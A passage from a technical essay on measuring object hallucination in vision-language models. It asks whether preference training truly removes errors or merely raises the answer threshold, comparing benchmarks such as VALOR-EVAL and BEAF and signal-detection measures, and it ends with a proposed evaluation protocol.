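coverage = annotated features the description names / all annotated features

A vaguer term, such as "clothes" for a red dress, counts towards faithfulness but not coverage.

Emu2 had by far the highest object faithfulness, at 94%, but covered only 14% of objects. GPT-4V had 62% faithfulness and 39% coverage. Ranking models by hallucination rate alone would put Emu2 first despite its low coverage.

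Researchers can use the two scores to identify a better model only when one score rises and the other does not fall. If faithfulness rises and coverage falls, as usually happens after preference training, they still have to match the models' coverage, as Lee did.

VALOR-EVAL also suggests a version of the expectation effect for captions. LLaVA-1.5's faithfulness for objects was 84.5% on randomly chosen GQA images and 72.1% on images with missing companions. If training removed schema-consistent errors, this 12-point gap should close without a loss of coverage. But the images with missing companions contained 1.7 more objects on average, so clutter may explain some of the gap. Each set had only 50 images, and the gap was just 2 to 2.5 points for InstructBLIP and GPT-4V.

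### Removing one object from a photograph

Comparing two images that are the same except for one object avoids the problem of clutter. For *BEAF*, Moon, Nam and colleagues (2024) made 1,727 altered copies of 500 MSCOCO photographs, using software to erase an object and fill in the background. Annotators then cleaned up shadows and fragments, since a leftover tail would suggest a cat. Each erased object had been in the original scene, so most are probably plausible there. The filled-in background also makes the object's absence visible, unlike the black rectangles in POPEv2.

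Each model answers the same question, such as "Is there an apple in this image?", about both versions. BEAF, short for "before-after", sorts the pairs of answers into four groups:

| Object present | Object erased | BEAF's name |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | true understanding (TU) |
| yes | yes | stubbornness, positive (SBp) |
| no | no | stubbornness, negative (SBn) |
| no | yes | ignorance (IG) |

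A fifth score, indecision, is the share of questions about *other* objects whose answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In one example, erasing a couch made a model answer a question about a book incorrectly.

The stubbornness scores clearly distinguish removal from hiding. If ignorance is zero, the model at the start of this section has an SBp of 30% and an SBn of 10%. Removal lowers SBp to 11% and leaves SBn at 10%. Hiding also lowers SBp to 11%, but it raises SBn to 27%, so the model has mostly exchanged one kind of stubbornness for the other.

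True understanding is less reliable than its name suggests. From the definitions,

TU = H − F + IG

and IG was below 1% for every model tested. TU is therefore almost exactly the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, which depends on the threshold. The table gives the results for the smaller models, with d′ and c worked out from their "yes" rates.

| Model | TU | SBp | SBn | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
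| LLaVA-1.5 | 32.6% | 61.3% | 6.0% | 1.3 | −0.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 33.5% | 51.3% | 14.6% | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 24.6% | 72.1% | 3.3% | 1.3 | −1.2 |
| Shikra | 52.7% | 31.2% | 15.7% | 1.5 | −0.3 |

InstructBLIP scores 9 points higher than mPLUG-Owl2 on TU but is less sensitive. Moving LLaVA-1.5's threshold to the midpoint would raise its TU to about 47% without improving its vision, and Shikra's lead over it would shrink from 20 points to about 6.

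Editing can leave traces that a model learns to associate with "no", especially if its training also used altered images. The questions behind the indecision score help detect this, because some ask about an object that is still present in an edited picture. None of the six models that Moon and colleagues tested was a preference-trained version of another, so their BEAF results don't show what such training does.

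### Wrong pictures and blank ones

An improvement that depends on the image should largely disappear when someone swaps the image. In Lee's test, this happened for RLAIF-V but not for CHAIR-DPO. The test used captions that neither version had written, so it could have missed some improvements.

Blank images are a weaker test, since a model can learn to recognise them and nothing else, as happened in the experiments by Ahmed and colleagues. They are more useful for working out how far a model could get without looking. Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, compute for each of their spatial tasks the best score φ that a fixed rule could reach without the image, and report

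lift = (score − φ) / (1 − φ)

Of 18 models asked to measure the body parts of beetles, 15 did no better than a rule that gave the same number for every specimen. For chairs, the rule might be to answer "yes" whenever the question names an expected object. If that rule were right 70% of the time on ordinary photographs, a model with 85% accuracy would have a lift of 0.5.

### Asking in other ways

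An error that no longer appears in a model's captions may return when someone asks about the object. Error rates can differ greatly between these two tasks. On the AMBER benchmark, 11.5% of the objects in the original LLaVA's captions were false, but when asked directly about absent target objects, the model correctly denied only 4.4% of them. If training removes an error, the model should make it less often both in captions and in answers to direct questions.

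A question that presupposes an absent object, such as "What colour are the chairs?" when the image has none, is harder still, because a model cannot get it right by answering "no". A model that has only become less likely to mention chairs may well answer "brown". The test needs matching questions about chairs that are present, or a model could pass by rejecting every premise. It also needs questions about absent objects that would be unexpected in the scene, such as giraffes, and HalluScope has no questions of that kind.

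Rewording can expose another imitation of caution. A model may answer "no" because it demands more evidence, or only because it prefers the word "no". Dong and colleagues separated the two in language models that had to judge whether using a tool was wise. They also asked the reverse question, whether using it would be a mistake, so that "no" now meant acting. If t is the real threshold and b the preference for "no", then

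threshold measured with the direct question = t + b

threshold measured with the reversed question = t − b

Suppose "Is there a chair?" gives +0.5 and "Is the room free of chairs?" gives +0.1, once the answers are recoded so that both measure readiness to report a chair. Then t is 0.3 and b is 0.2. In 4 of the 16 models that Dong and colleagues tested this way, the preference for "no" accounted for nearly all the apparent caution. The other 12 were still cautious without that preference.

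Repeated sampling shows whether an error has become less probable or has only dropped below the most probable answer. In an example from Yin and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 gives "yes" a probability of 8.8% when asked about an absent phone. The model never makes this mistake if it always picks the likelier answer, but if it samples its answers, ten tries will include at least one "yes" about 60% of the time. Enough attempts will produce almost any error, so the comparison should use the same number of attempts before and after training, and also ask about objects that are present.

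Hedged wording is not evidence of removal either. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) warn in *Machine Psychometrics* that a model may learn to sound uncertain without changing its threshold for asserting things. The caption "there may be chairs around the table" should count as a weaker report of chairs rather than as no report.

### Comparing probes with answers

Researchers with access to a model's internal states can find the source of an improvement by comparing the sensitivity (d′) of probes and answers, as Laubrock did for texts. For images, if d′ rises for both the probe and the answers, the model probably represents the scene better. If d′ rises only for the answers, training has taught the model to use information it already had, which still counts as removal. If d′ changes for neither and c rises, the errors are hidden.

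A probe can succeed for the wrong reasons. Laubrock kept each human text and all the AI texts derived from it together when dividing the data for training and testing, so that no probe could succeed by recognising a topic. Image pairs need to be kept together too. A probe might also detect the editing rather than the missing chair. A classifier trained only to spot edited pictures would show how much of the probe's success the editing could explain.

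Laubrock also copied internal states between versions of a model before and after fine-tuning. From about halfway through the network, copying the states at positions after the text transferred the change in authorship judgments, but copying those at the text's own positions did not. The same experiment with image positions could show whether preference training changes how a model encodes a room or how it uses that encoding to answer.

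### When d′ itself misleads

These comparisons fail if a model finds every present object. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, had six language models either copy a word or make one up, then judge which they had done. When the judgment came immediately, the models recognised their own words every time, so differences in d′ came entirely from the false-alarm rate. The researchers concluded that d′ measured how conservative the models were, not how well they told the sources apart.

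Part of the trouble is that z(1) is infinite. The usual correction, which both Ranjan and colleagues and Rayeed and colleagues apply, is

corrected rate = (number of "yes" answers + 0.5) / (number of questions + 1)

The z-score of the corrected hit rate is about 2.5 for 72 hits out of 72 and 3.4 for 1,500 out of 1,500, so d′ rises by 0.9 only because the test is longer.

A change of threshold can then look exactly like removal. Suppose a model detects 99.99% of present objects, and training raises its threshold until false alarms fall from 30% to 11%. Its true hit rate falls to 99.87%, but a test with 72 present objects will probably show no misses before or after training, and the measured d′ will rise by 0.7, as it did in the example of real removal. Confidence curves do not help, because they all lie close together in the same corner of the plot. The remedy is to include present objects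 that are small or partly hidden, so that the model misses some. BEAF comes close to this problem, since several of its models affirmed 94% to 97% of the objects in the original photographs.

### When a higher threshold is the right result

Hiding errors can still be worthwhile. Across 100 rooms with chairs and 100 without, the original model in this section's example would miss the chairs in 10 rooms and invent chairs in 30. The model with the higher threshold would miss them in 27 and invent them in 11. If a false report does five times as much harm as an omission, the higher threshold reduces total harm from 160 units to 82. Real removal would reduce it to 65, because false reports would fall to 11 while omissions stayed at 10. If an omission does five times as much harm as a false report, the higher threshold raises the total from 80 to 146.

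Dong and colleagues steered copies of models towards acting, then trained the original models to imitate those copies. This training moved the threshold for acting without significantly changing sensitivity. Accuracy rose in models that had been too cautious and fell in those that had been too ready to act. A developer who wants fewer false reports may reasonably choose a higher threshold, but should describe the result as greater caution and report the omissions too.

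### A minimum protocol

The table lists what each measure should show if training removed the errors or hid them.

| Measure | Removal | Hiding | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| confidence curve | more hits at equal false alarms | same curve, new point | probabilities near 0 or 1 |
| adjusted expectation effect | shrinks, hits unchanged | unchanged, or shrinks as expected objects lose hits | expected objects look like things present |
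| Cog and coverage | Cog falls, coverage holds | both fall | early stopping also lowers Cog |
| faithfulness at equal coverage | rises | unchanged | errors in automatic matching |
| paired images | SBp falls, SBn holds | SBp falls, SBn rises | traces of editing |
| swapped image | advantage disappears | advantage remains or never existed | borrowed captions |
| presupposing question | fewer false premises accepted | error returns | blanket rejection of premises |
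| rewording and repetition | error stays rare | error returns | unequal numbers of attempts |
| probe and answers | answers gain sensitivity | only c changes | probe uses an irrelevant cue |

The protocol below is a synthesis. None of the studies discussed here ran all of it on a model before and after preference training.

1. Compare the trained model with the original and with a sham. For questions, the sham is the original model with its threshold shifted to give the same "yes" rate. For captions, it is the original stopped early at equal recall. Choose the shift on half of the images and compare the models on the other half, as Lee did, so that the sham does not fit the noise in the test.
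2. Make 500 image pairs in which the erased object is expected and 500 in which it is not, with some objects that are hard to see. Treating the models' answers as independent, the standard error of a change in d′ would be about 0.14 for each set at the rates in this section's example. A change of 0.7 would be obvious, but one of 0.2 could be chance.
3. Ask about each object with direct and reversed wording, and record the probability of each answer. Report H, F, d′ and c separately for expected and unexpected objects.
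4. Collect captions of the same images, and report coverage alongside the false objects of each kind.
5. Take the false objects that disappeared from the captions and ask about them, both directly and with questions that presuppose them. Ask the same about an equal number of real objects.
6. Repeat the questions with swapped images and, if the weights are available, compare probes with answers.

Training has removed schema-consistent errors to the extent that the trained model beats the sham on expected objects, keeps its hits and coverage, and does not repeat the errors in step 5. Most trained models will probably show some removal and some hiding, so the useful result is how much of each there is.
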